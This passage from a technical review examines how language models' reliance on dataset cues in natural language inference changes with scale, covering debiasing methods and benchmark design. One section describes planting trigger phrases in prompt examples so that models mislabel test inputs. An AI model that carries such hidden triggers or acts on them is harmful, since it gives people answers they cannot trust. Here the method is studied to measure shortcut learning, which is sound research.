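| GPT-3.5 | 92.3% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 55.3% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 76.2% | 50.8% | 58.7% | 52.4% |

Precision changed by at most seven points, so the models mostly recognised fewer entailments. Common names hurt performance more than rare ones in every model. The researchers conclude that the more text about something a model was trained on, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about it. For a pair about Helsinki, for example, the model has memorised many facts about the city, but none about apple exports.

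A larger model has memorised more such facts, so it might do worse on invented statements about well-known places unless it also makes better use of the premise.

### Common and rare verbs

The second bias concerns how often words occur overall. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and entailment often runs from specific to general, as from "sprint" to "run". A model could therefore answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has a more common verb phrase than the premise. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "contains" is far more common than "consists chiefly of".

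McKenna and colleagues estimated these frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books and excluded the third of pairs with roughly equal frequencies. By their counts, the frequency rule is right for about 82% of the remaining Levy/Holt pairs but only 54% of the remaining RTE pairs. With random premises, and placeholders to exclude the effect of memory, the models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 times (LLaMA), 1.8 times (GPT-3.5) and 2.0 times (PaLM) as often when the rule predicted entailment as when it did not. Because this cue depends on comparing the two sentences, it is not a hypothesis-only cue and has more in common with lexical overlap.

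### Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters

Later work from the same group at Edinburgh tries to make use of this bias. In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) call the truth of the hypothesis alone a "fragile proxy" for whether the premise entails it. Their method has the model rewrite a premise as several similar statements that it treats as true, answer the inference question for each, and combine the answers.

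The first comparison by size came from Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*. They measured the bias as the difference in how often a model answers "entailment" (*E*) for attested and other hypotheses:

$$B = P(E \mid \text{attested}) - P(E \mid \text{not attested})$$

They also measured how well each model separates entailments from other pairs, using the area under the precision-recall curve without rescaling, and repeated this after replacing the names or nouns. These are the results for the two sizes of Llama 3, with four examples in the prompt:

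| Measure | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bias *B*, random premises | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| Bias *B*, random premises, step-by-step reasoning | 13.9 | 16.0 |
| Bias *B*, original pairs | 21.3 | 27.6 |
| Area, Levy/Holt | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Area, Levy/Holt with rare names | 61.8 | 72.0 |
| Area, Levy/Holt with common names | 59.1 | 69.6 |
| Area, SNLI | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Area, SNLI with other nouns | 78.3 | 80.3 |

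The larger model is less biased with random premises and more biased on the original pairs. The random premises are the better test because, in the original pairs, the premise may also entail a hypothesis that the model believes, so a model can get a positive bias score by reading the premise well, without relying on memory. But the larger model's advantage on random premises is only four points, and with 1,784 pairs each score has a standard error of about two. This advantage also disappears when the models reason step by step.

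The replaced names give a clearer result. Common names cost both sizes almost eight points, rare names cost both about five, and the new nouns in SNLI cost both between nine and ten. The 70-billion-parameter model is better on every version of the test, but it loses just as much when memory can't help. (The loss on SNLI probably has another cause, because its sentences are about unnamed people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models had seen SNLI in pretraining.)

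A model with a lower bias could still make more errors of this kind. Let *a* be the share of hypotheses that a model believes. With random premises, its overall error rate is

$$P(E) = P(E \mid \text{not attested}) + a\,B$$

*B* is about a sixth lower for the larger Llama 3 than for the smaller one. If the larger model treats 20% more of the hypotheses as true, *aB* is the same for both. The paper doesn't give *a* for either model, so we can't tell whether greater knowledge cancels out the larger model's small advantage.

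Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 11,000 machine-made pairs whose statements are false but whose logic holds, such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and "Steve Jobs died in London". This reduced the bias on random premises from 23.1 to 6.0 for the smaller Llama 3 and from 19.2 to 8.3 for the larger one. On pairs with replaced names, the smaller model then scored roughly the same as the larger one had before fine-tuning. As with BERT and counterexamples to the overlap rule, changing the training data helped about as much as a large increase in model size.

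The same training made models favour the other cue. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, split Levy/Holt into pairs that fit the frequency rule and pairs that break it:

| Llama 3 | Fits the rule | Breaks the rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 74.0 | 61.7 | 12.3 |
| 70 billion | 84.3 | 70.6 | 13.7 |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned | 85.2 | 62.5 | 22.7 |
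| 70 billion, fine-tuned | 85.3 | 69.7 | 15.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the gap is nearly the same at both sizes. Fine-tuning almost doubled it for the smaller model, which the researchers describe as greater reliance on frequency. That model improved on pairs that fit the rule, while its score on pairs that break it stayed about the same. The training pairs encourage this, because in the entailed ones the verbs of the hypothesis are on average nearly six times as common as those of the premise, compared with only 5% more common in MultiNLI. The larger model changed much less, perhaps because it was already doing well on pairs that fit the rule. The researchers tested only one model above 8 billion parameters, and caution that their results may not hold for much larger ones.

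### Triggers planted in the prompt

The other evidence for inverse scaling comes from an experiment that put the cue in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave decoders four solved examples of a task such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. They added a trigger to the end of every example that had one of the labels. The trigger was either a single common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test sentences that had the other label. A model that has linked the trigger to the first label will get these wrong.

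The tests covered two sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT on three sets of reviews (SST-2 and MR for films, CR for products) and on OLID, social media posts to be classified as offensive or not. In the table, the first number is accuracy with ordinary prompts and test sentences. The numbers in brackets are the drops in accuracy, in points, with the word as the trigger and then with the sentence.

| Model | SST-2 | MR | CR | OLID |
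|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2 (0.2 / 4.1) | 50.8 (0.9 / 8.2) | 52.4 (2.0 / 42.5) | – |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3 (51.1 / 48.1) | 63.5 (41.5 / 52.7) | 60.0 (8.6 / 49.7) | – |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 90.1 (5.8 / 21.8) | 83.2 (16.2 / 17.5) | 90.1 (7.8 / 49.8) | 73.2 (5.4 / 29.2) |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 86.1 (0.8 / 27.4) | 80.5 (13.7 / 17.4) | 89.3 (3.8 / 58.6) | 75.1 (3.5 / 20.2) |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 93.5 (8.5 / 23.6) | 87.5 (12.5 / 20.1) | 89.0 (5.4 / 49.2) | 77.1 (11.2 / 25.1) |
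| OPT, 13 billion | 96.0 (20.6 / 33.7) | 91.6 (15.6 / 31.2) | 92.3 (24.4 / 34.6) | 80.1 (15.2 / 32.2) |

Tang and colleagues checked that the trigger has little effect by itself. Adding it only to the prompt changed accuracy by less than five points in every case but one (GPT-2 large gained 6.4 points on SST-2 with the sentence trigger), and adding it only to the test sentences changed accuracy by less than four. The large drops therefore come from having the trigger in both places, and are good evidence that decoders pick up planted cues. Their second conclusion, that larger models do so more, is much less certain.

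With the word as the trigger, average accuracy drops by 1.0 points for GPT-2 base and 33.7 for GPT-2 large. But GPT-2 base scores about 50% on tasks with two labels, no better than guessing, so it had apparently learned nothing from the examples and had only half as far to fall as a perfect model. With the sentence as the trigger, it still lost 42.5 points on CR, which is most of its accuracy and not far short of GPT-2 large's 49.7.

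The trend for OPT is uneven. Going from 1.3 to 2.7 billion parameters reduced the drop caused by the word cue on all four datasets, and nearly all of the increase came with the step to 13 billion. With the sentence cue on CR, the largest model instead lost the least.

Part of the trend also comes from measuring drops in points. Suppose that a model gives the trigger's label for a share *f* of the test sentences and otherwise has its usual accuracy *A*. Then

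$$\text{drop} = A - (1-f)\,A = f A$$

A more accurate model has a larger drop even if it follows the trigger equally often. Dividing each drop by the accuracy and averaging over the four datasets gives these estimates of *f*:

| Trigger | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 10% | 7% | 11% | 21% |
| Sentence | 35% | 36% | 34% | 37% |

Model size makes no difference with the sentence trigger, which is the stronger of the two, and only the largest model stands out with the word trigger. Tang and colleagues used the ten prompts that did best on validation data and don't report how much the drops vary between prompts, so we can't rule out that one unusual model produced the trend.

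They also report inverse scaling in information extraction, where the model finds the director's name in a question about a film or the departure date in a request for a flight. The trigger was a pair of marks or words placed around the right answer in the examples but around something else in the test. The OPT figures contradict the claim, since the 13-billion-parameter model lost less than the 1.3-billion-parameter one in all four comparisons (6.6 against 15.6 points in the clearest case).

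None of these tasks is natural language inference, which Tang and colleagues left out because decoders did poorly at it when learning from examples in a prompt. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026.

### Lazier models or better learners

In these prompts, the trigger predicts the label perfectly. If every positive example ends in "This is a shortcut." and no negative one does, a rule about that sentence fits the examples as well as a rule about the review. A human reader ignores the sentence because of what they know about reviews, not because of anything in the prompt. A model has to learn from the examples to pick up a planted cue, so greater use of these cues might just reflect a greater ability to learn from a prompt.

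There is good evidence that larger models are better at following patterns in the prompt. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models 16 examples of each label and swapped the labels, so that positive reviews were marked "negative" and vice versa. The test examples kept their true labels, so a model that follows the prompt should score well below 50%. The experiment covered six two-label tasks, including RTE. Small models kept using the labels in their ordinary sense even when all the labels in the prompt were wrong. Larger ones followed the examples, and the accuracy of text-davinci-002 (an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI) fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

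In a second experiment, the labels were the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", so a model had to learn from the examples what each label meant. On RTE, PaLM performed at chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but much better with 540 billion. The three models had the same training data and procedure, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than most comparisons do. The evidence from GPT-3 is less clear, and it suggests that size alone doesn't determine which models follow the examples. Even the model with 175 billion parameters fell only to chance when all the labels were swapped, and the paper therefore counts every GPT-3 model as "small".

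Swapped labels and planted triggers test much the same ability, which is picking up a link between input and label that exists only in the prompt. Whether researchers call this learning or laziness depends on whether they want the model to follow the link. It is therefore hard to tell from the drops in accuracy how much a model prefers cues without knowing how readily it learns the intended rule from the same number of examples. OPT's higher accuracy at 13 billion parameters suggests that it is also better at the intended task at that size.

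Larger models also have more knowledge of the task before they get any examples, which should protect them against triggers. Instruction tuning seems to strengthen this protection. With swapped labels, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM never fell below chance, whereas plain PaLM fell as low as 31%. But text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and readily followed the swapped labels, so the effect may depend on the tuning method. Tang and colleagues' models had no instruction tuning, which is another reason their results may not apply to current chat models.

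More recent results fit the idea that learning and being misled go together. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave small decoders examples with swapped labels, and their answers matched the swapped labels about half the time on two sets of film reviews. That is what we would expect from guessing, so the examples confused the models without teaching them the new rule. (The paper stresses that its "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it could not have been anything else.)

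*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tests reliance on written reasoning rather than examples, by altering a step in a model's reasoning and checking whether the final answer follows the altered step. Measured reliance rose from 0.27 to 0.98 between the 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, and from 0.07 to 0.73 between the 1- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. No model corrected the error more than 6% of the time. The models can't solve this task without the reasoning steps, so they are right to rely on them, but a wrong step therefore misleads a larger model more often.

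How much of this applies to the cues in MultiNLI depends on whether a prompt contains them. About 7% of MultiNLI's hypotheses include one of the four negation words in the worst-group benchmark, so only a fifth of prompts with three random examples would contain one. Pairs with complete overlap make up 0.6% of the data and would appear in fewer than 2% of such prompts. Yuan and colleagues found that the largest Llama 2 model answered "entailment" to almost every overlap pair after three random MultiNLI examples. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned this from the examples, which more likely strengthened a tendency it already had.

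## Biases nobody has named, found with weak models

The researchers who planted triggers in prompts could measure their effect because they had chosen the triggers. HANS and the worst-group benchmark depend on someone having noticed a cue, so a model could do well on both and still use a pattern that nobody has looked for. PECO and forgettable examples don't need a list of cues. Neither do two methods from 2020 that use a weak model, meaning one that is too small or too briefly trained to learn the task well.

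Both methods assume that cues are easier to learn than the task. If so, an example that the weak model labels correctly with high confidence probably contains a cue that points to the right label, and an example that it gets confidently wrong probably contains a cue that points to the wrong one. The researchers then train a stronger main model to pay less attention to the examples that the weak model confidently gets right.

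### What weak models pick up

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, first tested the assumption that a model learns a bias before it learns the task. They added a digit to 30% of MultiNLI's hypotheses and made it match the label in 60% to 90% of those cases. BERT-base did learn the digit first. Early in fine-tuning, it got almost every test example right when the digit matched the label and almost every one wrong when the digit did not.

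Their weak model is therefore another copy of BERT-base, trained on only 2,000 random MultiNLI examples for three epochs. They trained ten copies to see whether the result was stable. One never learned anything, and the others scored 61% to 65% on MultiNLI's development set. These nine got 72% to 77% right on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier also got right, and 48% to 50% on the rest. In a similar split by word overlap, they got 79% to 85% and 56% to 59%. The weak models rely on both cues, but they have also learned some of the task, because they do better than chance on examples where the cues fail.

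Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the model's size instead, fine-tuning BERT-tiny on all of MultiNLI, where it reached 67% accuracy. They then categorized 1,000 training examples that it had confidently got wrong. It answered "contradiction" for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis, and "entailment" for 51%, most with a hypothesis that shared at least five words with the premise. For example, BERT-tiny labelled "Jon didn't say anything" a contradiction of a premise in which Jon stands in silence.

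Both of these cues were already well known, so finding them is a good check on the method but not a discovery. The one new suggestion is that words with a negative tone, such as "dull" and "boring", also led BERT-tiny to answer "contradiction". Sanh and colleagues didn't follow this up. Only 3% of the errors were "neutral" answers, although MultiNLI's hypotheses also contain cues for neutral, so the most confident errors may reveal only the strongest cues.

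### Training against the weak model

One way to use the weak model is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities during training. If *w*<sub>j</sub> and *m*<sub>j</sub> are the probabilities that the weak and main models give to label *j*, the combined probability is

$$e_j = \frac{w_j\, m_j}{\sum_k w_k\, m_k}$$

The training loss is −log *e*<sub>c</sub>, where *c* is the correct label. Only the main model's weights change, and the researchers discard the weak model afterwards. Suppose that a hypothesis contains "didn't" and the weak model gives 90% to contradiction and 5% to each of the other labels. The main model gives 60% to the correct label and 20% to each of the others. These numbers are made up, but they show what happens when the cue is right and when it is wrong:

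| Correct label | Weak × main, correct label | Sum over the three labels | Combined probability of correct label | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 | 0.56 | 96% | 0.04 |
| Entailment | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 | 0.22 | 14% | 0.86 |

The size of the loss gradient on the main model's score for the correct label is one minus the combined probability. In ordinary training it would be 0.40 for both examples. Here it is about 24 times as large for the example that goes against the cue as for the one that fits it. The main model also gains nothing from learning that "didn't" suggests contradiction, because the weak model already supplies that information.

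Utama and colleagues also tried confidence regularization. This method trains the main model to match the probabilities from a normally trained copy of BERT, after making them less certain wherever the weak model is confident and right. The table shows results with BERT-base as the main model, averaged over five runs for Utama and colleagues and six for Sanh and colleagues.

| Study | Training | MultiNLI | HANS | Hard subset |
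|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | ordinary | 84.5% | 61.5% | – |
| Utama and colleagues | product of experts | 80.7% | 68.5% | – |
| Utama and colleagues | confidence regularization | 83.9% | 67.7% | – |
| Sanh and colleagues | ordinary | 84.5% | 62.4% | 77.0% |
| Sanh and colleagues | product of experts | 81.4% | 68.8% | 76.5% |
| Sanh and colleagues | product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 67.9% | 77.6% |

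The gains on HANS are five to seven points, about what earlier researchers got by telling the method to look for word overlap (a product of experts with that cue scored 67.9%). They are smaller than the ten points that BERT-large gained over BERT-base in the ten-seed comparison. Part of the gain comes from the model answering "non-entailment" more often. In Sanh and colleagues' experiment, the product of experts raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 27% to 56% but lowered it on entailed pairs from 98% to 81%.

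Accuracy on the hard subset barely changed, so the method reduced reliance on overlap without clearly reducing reliance on the hypothesis, even though BERT-tiny had also picked up negation. Results on other NLI datasets were mixed. Utama and colleagues found that confidence regularization raised accuracy on all four datasets they tried, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, but a version aimed only at overlap lowered it on two of them. Sanh and colleagues' model, trained on SNLI, gained over four points on SciTail but lost six on a diagnostic set of varied linguistic phenomena.

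MultiNLI scores are lower because a weak model is also confident and right about examples that are simply easy, and down-weighting those wastes training data. Utama and colleagues recovered some accuracy by fading out the weak model's influence during training. When they faded it out completely in a similar experiment on paraphrases, the main model relied on overlap as much as it had originally, so it could still learn the cue at the end of training.

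### A version from 2026

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that ELECTRA-small, with 14 million parameters, scored 89.1% on SNLI with product-of-experts training and 89.3% with ordinary training. The method reduced the share of the model's answers that matched those of a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%.

We can learn little about unnamed cues from this result, because the hypothesis-only model targets a named one. The method also divides each example's loss by the hypothesis-only model's confidence raised to the power 1.5, whether or not that model is right, so it is not a product of experts. An example on which the model is 90% sure gets less than a third of the weight of one on which it is 40% sure. This scheme would give "Jon didn't say anything" less weight, whereas a real product of experts would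 give it more.

The hypothesis-only model also seems to have been poor. Mathew gives its accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. The 57.7% figure can't be right for the model in the comparison, because two models with accuracies of 89.1% and 57.7% must agree on at least 46.8% of examples. An accuracy of 45.8% is far below the roughly 70% that other hypothesis-only encoders reach on SNLI, so the model missed many of the cues that the method was supposed to remove. The paper's comparison of different weighting strengths is simulated.

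### What a weak model can't reveal

Sanh and colleagues varied the weak model from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters while keeping BERT-base as the main model. With larger weak models, the main model did better on non-entailed HANS pairs and worse on MultiNLI. With BERT-medium as the weak model, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its 28% accuracy on MultiNLI was worse than guessing.

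The main model had only swapped one fixed answer for another, though Sanh and colleagues describe this as better generalization at the expense of ordinary accuracy. BERT-medium gets about 80% of MultiNLI right, so its confident answers reflect competence at the task as well as cues. A main model trained to correct it can learn little except to give different answers.

A weak model finds only the cues it can learn, which limits what the method can contribute to the question of scale. If a cue requires a large model, for example because it depends on facts memorised in pretraining, BERT-tiny will miss it and the examples that contain it will look unbiased. Using a stronger weak model doesn't fix this, because it starts to solve the task itself.

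Utama and colleagues' approach looks more promising for large models, since it limits the weak model's training data instead of its size. But they aimed for a weak model with 60% to 70% accuracy, and a prompted GPT-3 scored 78% on MultiNLI with 16 examples. A large decoder may rely mainly on cues too briefly to serve as the weak model, or may never do so. Neither group varied the size of the main model, so their results don't show whether larger models share fewer of a weak model's errors.

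Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that larger models find subtler correlations. Their evidence comes from datasets filtered in much the same way as SWAG. On HellaSWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the best score rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, it rose from 79% to 90%. Larger models may have found cues that the filters missed, but they may also have become better at the tasks, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

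### Treating every word as a possible cue

Another way to find biases without a list is to test every word in a dataset. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that no single word should carry information about the label in a language understanding task, because a word's effect always depends on context. A review containing "amazing" is usually positive, but someone who understands English wouldn't judge it by that word alone. By this standard, any correlation between one word and a label is an artifact.

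They test for such correlations with a standard statistic. If a word occurs *n* times and a share *p̂* of those occurrences have a given label, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share expected by chance, one third for SNLI. Because they tested 28,000 words, Gardner and colleagues divided the usual 1% significance level by 28,000, which requires a *z* of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times has to go with one label 57% of the time to pass that threshold, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%.

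Pointwise mutual information gives high scores to words with a high *p̂*, such as "nobody" and "sleeping". The new test also picks out very common words that are only slightly associated with one label. The words most strongly associated with neutral are "for" and "to", which fits annotators' habit of adding a purpose, and the word most strongly associated with entailment is "there".

A simple model of how people write data shows why such tilts are hard to avoid. Suppose that there are two labels and a writer discards a share *r* of the negative examples containing "amazing". The share of the remaining "amazing" examples that are positive is

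$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

For *r* = 0.1, this is 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the tilt but makes the test more sensitive, and with the same threshold it would detect the tilt after about 9,000 occurrences. Larger datasets therefore have more detectable artifacts, although a 2.6-point tilt helps a model very little on any one example.

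To see whether models use these words, Gardner and colleagues gave a fine-tuned ALBERT-base only a single word as input. For each label in SNLI, the model gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most associated with it than for the 50 least associated. A model given only one word might reasonably rely on it, so this doesn't show how the model treats the word in a full sentence pair, as they acknowledge. The difference was only two points for RoBERTa-base, but they tested it on the much smaller RTE dataset, so the experiment doesn't show an effect of model size.

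### Whether the standard is too strict

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing single words is not enough. For example, a training set of four phrases might label "very good" and "not bad" positive and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorise the four phrases and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but the problem recurs with longer phrases, and data balanced for every combination of words would contain nothing to learn.

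They also think complete balance is undesirable, because people rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model without them would understand less. They suggest letting models decline to answer when the context is insufficient, and using a few examples in a prompt instead of large-scale fine-tuning. They recognise that models may still pick up cues in pretraining, and later tests of prompted decoders confirmed this.

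*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* calls a feature necessary for a label if replacing it would probably change the label, and sufficient if adding it would probably produce the label. A director's name in a film review is neither. The "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary for a contradiction when the premise describes growth, but "not" doesn't make every hypothesis a contradiction. So a larger model that responds strongly to negation may not be relying on it in a harmful way.

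*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show that words can correlate with labels without any bias in the writers. If one sentence in ten is negated in both positive and negative reviews, "delicious" appears mostly in positive reviews because most sentences aren't negated. For every word to be uninformative, half of the sentences in both kinds of review would have to be negated, which real text never comes close to. Even then, changing "was" to "wasn't" would reverse the meaning, so a word can matter to the label without being correlated with it.

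Eisenstein considers a correlation harmful if it involves a word that could change without changing the label, such as "pizza" when reviewers happen to like pizza. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a requirement that a model's predictions stay the same when irrelevant parts of the input change.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" helps classify reviews accurately, but not that using it shows a machine understands them. Their standard makes sense for a test set, where a correlation lets a model score well without understanding. It is too strict for judging what a model should learn, because it would count larger models as flawed for using "not" correctly. The alternatives are more reasonable, but they require someone to decide which parts of the input are irrelevant,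 which again means knowing the cues in advance.

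## How the choice of test and score changes the answer

Some of the disagreement about model size comes from the tests, not the models. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large on MultiNLI and ran both on several tests. The two models were pretrained on the same text, so the differences come from size. In the table, the HANS row averages results on the non-entailed pairs across its three parts, and the last column shows how many of BERT-base's errors BERT-large avoids.

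| Test | BERT-base | BERT-large | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, ordinary examples | 84.2% | 85.8% | 11% |
| SNLI pairs with one word replaced | 92.2% | 94.2% | 26% |
| Stress tests by Naik and colleagues, average | 74.3% | 77.2% | 11% |
| HANS, non-entailed pairs | 23.0% | 53.2% | 39% |

The larger model improves no more on the stress tests than on ordinary examples, but on HANS it makes about two fifths fewer errors than the smaller one. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would get a very different impression depending on which one they chose. The results appear to come from single runs, and this copy of BERT-base was probably lucky. It got 54.7% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, which is the top of the range among the 100 copies that McCoy and colleagues trained, so a typical copy would have made the gain on HANS look larger.

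### Hard subsets

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText as a hypothesis-only classifier to split the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets. They called the examples it labelled correctly "easy" and the rest "hard". About a third of SNLI's test set and almost half of MultiNLI's are hard. They then tested models that see both sentences on the easy and hard examples separately, including ESIM and DIIN, which predate BERT.

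The later scores come from papers on other subjects. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports a score for BERT-base on SNLI, and *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (2023) reports one for a DeBERTa with 184 million parameters. Sanh and colleagues tested BERT-tiny and BERT-base on the MultiNLI genres that are absent from its training data.

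| Dataset | Model | Parameters | All examples | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | ESIM | before BERT | 85.8% | 71.3% | 92.6% |
| SNLI | DIIN | before BERT | 86.5% | 72.7% | 93.4% |
| SNLI | BERT-base | 110 million | – | 80.5% | – |
| SNLI | DeBERTa | 184 million | 92.5% | 84.6% | about 96% |
| MultiNLI | ESIM | before BERT | 73.1% | 58.9% | 85.2% |
| MultiNLI | DIIN | before BERT | 76.5% | 64.4% | 86.8% |
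| MultiNLI | BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 68.2% | 48.5% | about 85% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-base | 110 million | 84.9% | 76.7% | about 92% |

(The approximate figures follow from the other two columns and the share of hard examples. For BERT-tiny and BERT-base they are rougher, because the overall score comes from the development set and the hard score from the test set.)

Accuracy on hard examples rises with size. BERT-tiny is about as accurate as ESIM on MultiNLI's easy examples but ten points worse on the hard ones, as we would expect from a model that relies mainly on cues.

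These scores are not strictly comparable, because papers define "hard" differently. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) built its own MultiNLI hard subsets from the validation data. The hypothesis-only model in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (2018) got 63.3% of SNLI's test pairs right, compared with fastText's 67.0%, so a hard subset made from its errors would be larger. *HypoNLI* selects hard examples by word patterns instead.

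The table also stops at 184 million parameters. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) includes a small comparison with a much larger model, testing a RoBERTa fine-tuned for NLI and a prompted GPT-4o on 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI pairs. RoBERTa got 98.9% of the easy pairs and 83.1% of the hard pairs right, and GPT-4o got 96.3% and 85.6%. The gap between easy and hard is five points smaller for GPT-4o, but half of that is because GPT-4o did worse on the easy pairs. GPT-4o got seven more hard pairs right than RoBERTa, which could be chance.

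### Cues that a weak filter leaves behind

As with SWAG's filter, a hard subset is free only of the cues that its own classifier found, and fastText is a weak classifier. On SNLI it gets 67% right from the hypotheses alone, while RoBERTa gets about 72%. The extra five points must come from examples that fastText got wrong, so a hypothesis-only RoBERTa labels at least 15% of the hard subset correctly. On MultiNLI, *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports 60.4% for a hypothesis-only RoBERTa-base, eight points above fastText, so the minimum there is about 17%. The hard examples therefore still contain information that a stronger model can extract without the premise, and a larger model that sees both sentences could improve on the hard subset by using subtler cues.

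The best evidence on how much a stronger filter would remove comes from Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. Their method, AFLite, turns each example into a vector using a model briefly trained on the task. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, deletes the examples that they most reliably label correctly, and repeats the process on what is left. They filtered SNLI with vectors from ESIM, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and trained new models on each version:

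| Model | Unfiltered | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT-large | Filtered with RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| BERT, hypothesis only | 71.5% | 52.3% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| Human annotators | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

The hypothesis-only RoBERTa scores five points higher on data filtered with the weakest model than on data filtered with RoBERTa itself. Smaller training sets explain little of the drop in accuracy after filtering, because the hypothesis-only RoBERTa still scored 70.4% when trained on a random sample the size of the smallest filtered set. Even with the strongest filter, its accuracy stays well above the chance level of a third. ESIM also sees the premise, so it is not a direct substitute for fastText.

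Human accuracy falls by ten points in the last column, so the filter also keeps examples that are difficult or have doubtful labels. Hard subsets probably have some of the same problem, and they may also contain more of another cue, word overlap with the premise. Ignatev and colleagues ranked hypotheses by how many word sequences they share with the premise, and this crude method was right more often on the hard pairs (44.6%) than on the easy ones (39.1%).

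### Premises that contain no information

Ignatev and colleagues also replaced every premise with "Something is happening," reasoning that a model that still gives the original label must have got it from the hypothesis. RoBERTa gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy pairs and 28.1% of the hard ones. Random guessing would give 33.3%, and Ignatev and colleagues take RoBERTa's below-chance score on the hard pairs as a sign of substantial bias.

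But the below-chance score doesn't show this, because the labels in the samples are unbalanced. The reported accuracies for each label imply that the hard sample has 114 entailments, 101 contradictions and 70 neutral pairs. The premise "Something is happening" neither confirms nor rules out most hypotheses, so a careful reader would almost always answer "neutral". That reader would match the original label for 24.6% of the hard pairs, which is below RoBERTa's score, and 31.9% of the easy ones. The evidence that RoBERTa uses the hypothesis is its 51.4% accuracy on the easy pairs, about 20 points above the careful reader's.

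Replacing the premise with "Something is happening." is better than removing it, because the replacement is an ordinary sentence. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (2021) tested models trained on full pairs with the premise removed. It concluded that BERT and RoBERTa are more robust than fastText and ESIM because they scored lower, but the missing premise may have disrupted them more. The 2025 experiment tested only one RoBERTa, so it can't show an effect of size. It would be easy to repeat with several sizes of one model.

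### Small edits that change the label

People create contrast sets and counterfactual edits by making small changes to examples that change their labels, so no classifier is needed to choose the examples. For instance, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" contradicts the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch". Changing the premise to "Two dogs are sitting on a couch" makes the same hypothesis an entailment. A model that uses only the hypothesis gives the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong.

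*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes a score for such tests, contrast consistency, which is the share of sets in which a model gets everything right. If 𝒞 is the collection of sets and *f*(*x*) the model's label for example *x*, then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}}\ \prod_{(x,y)\in C}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

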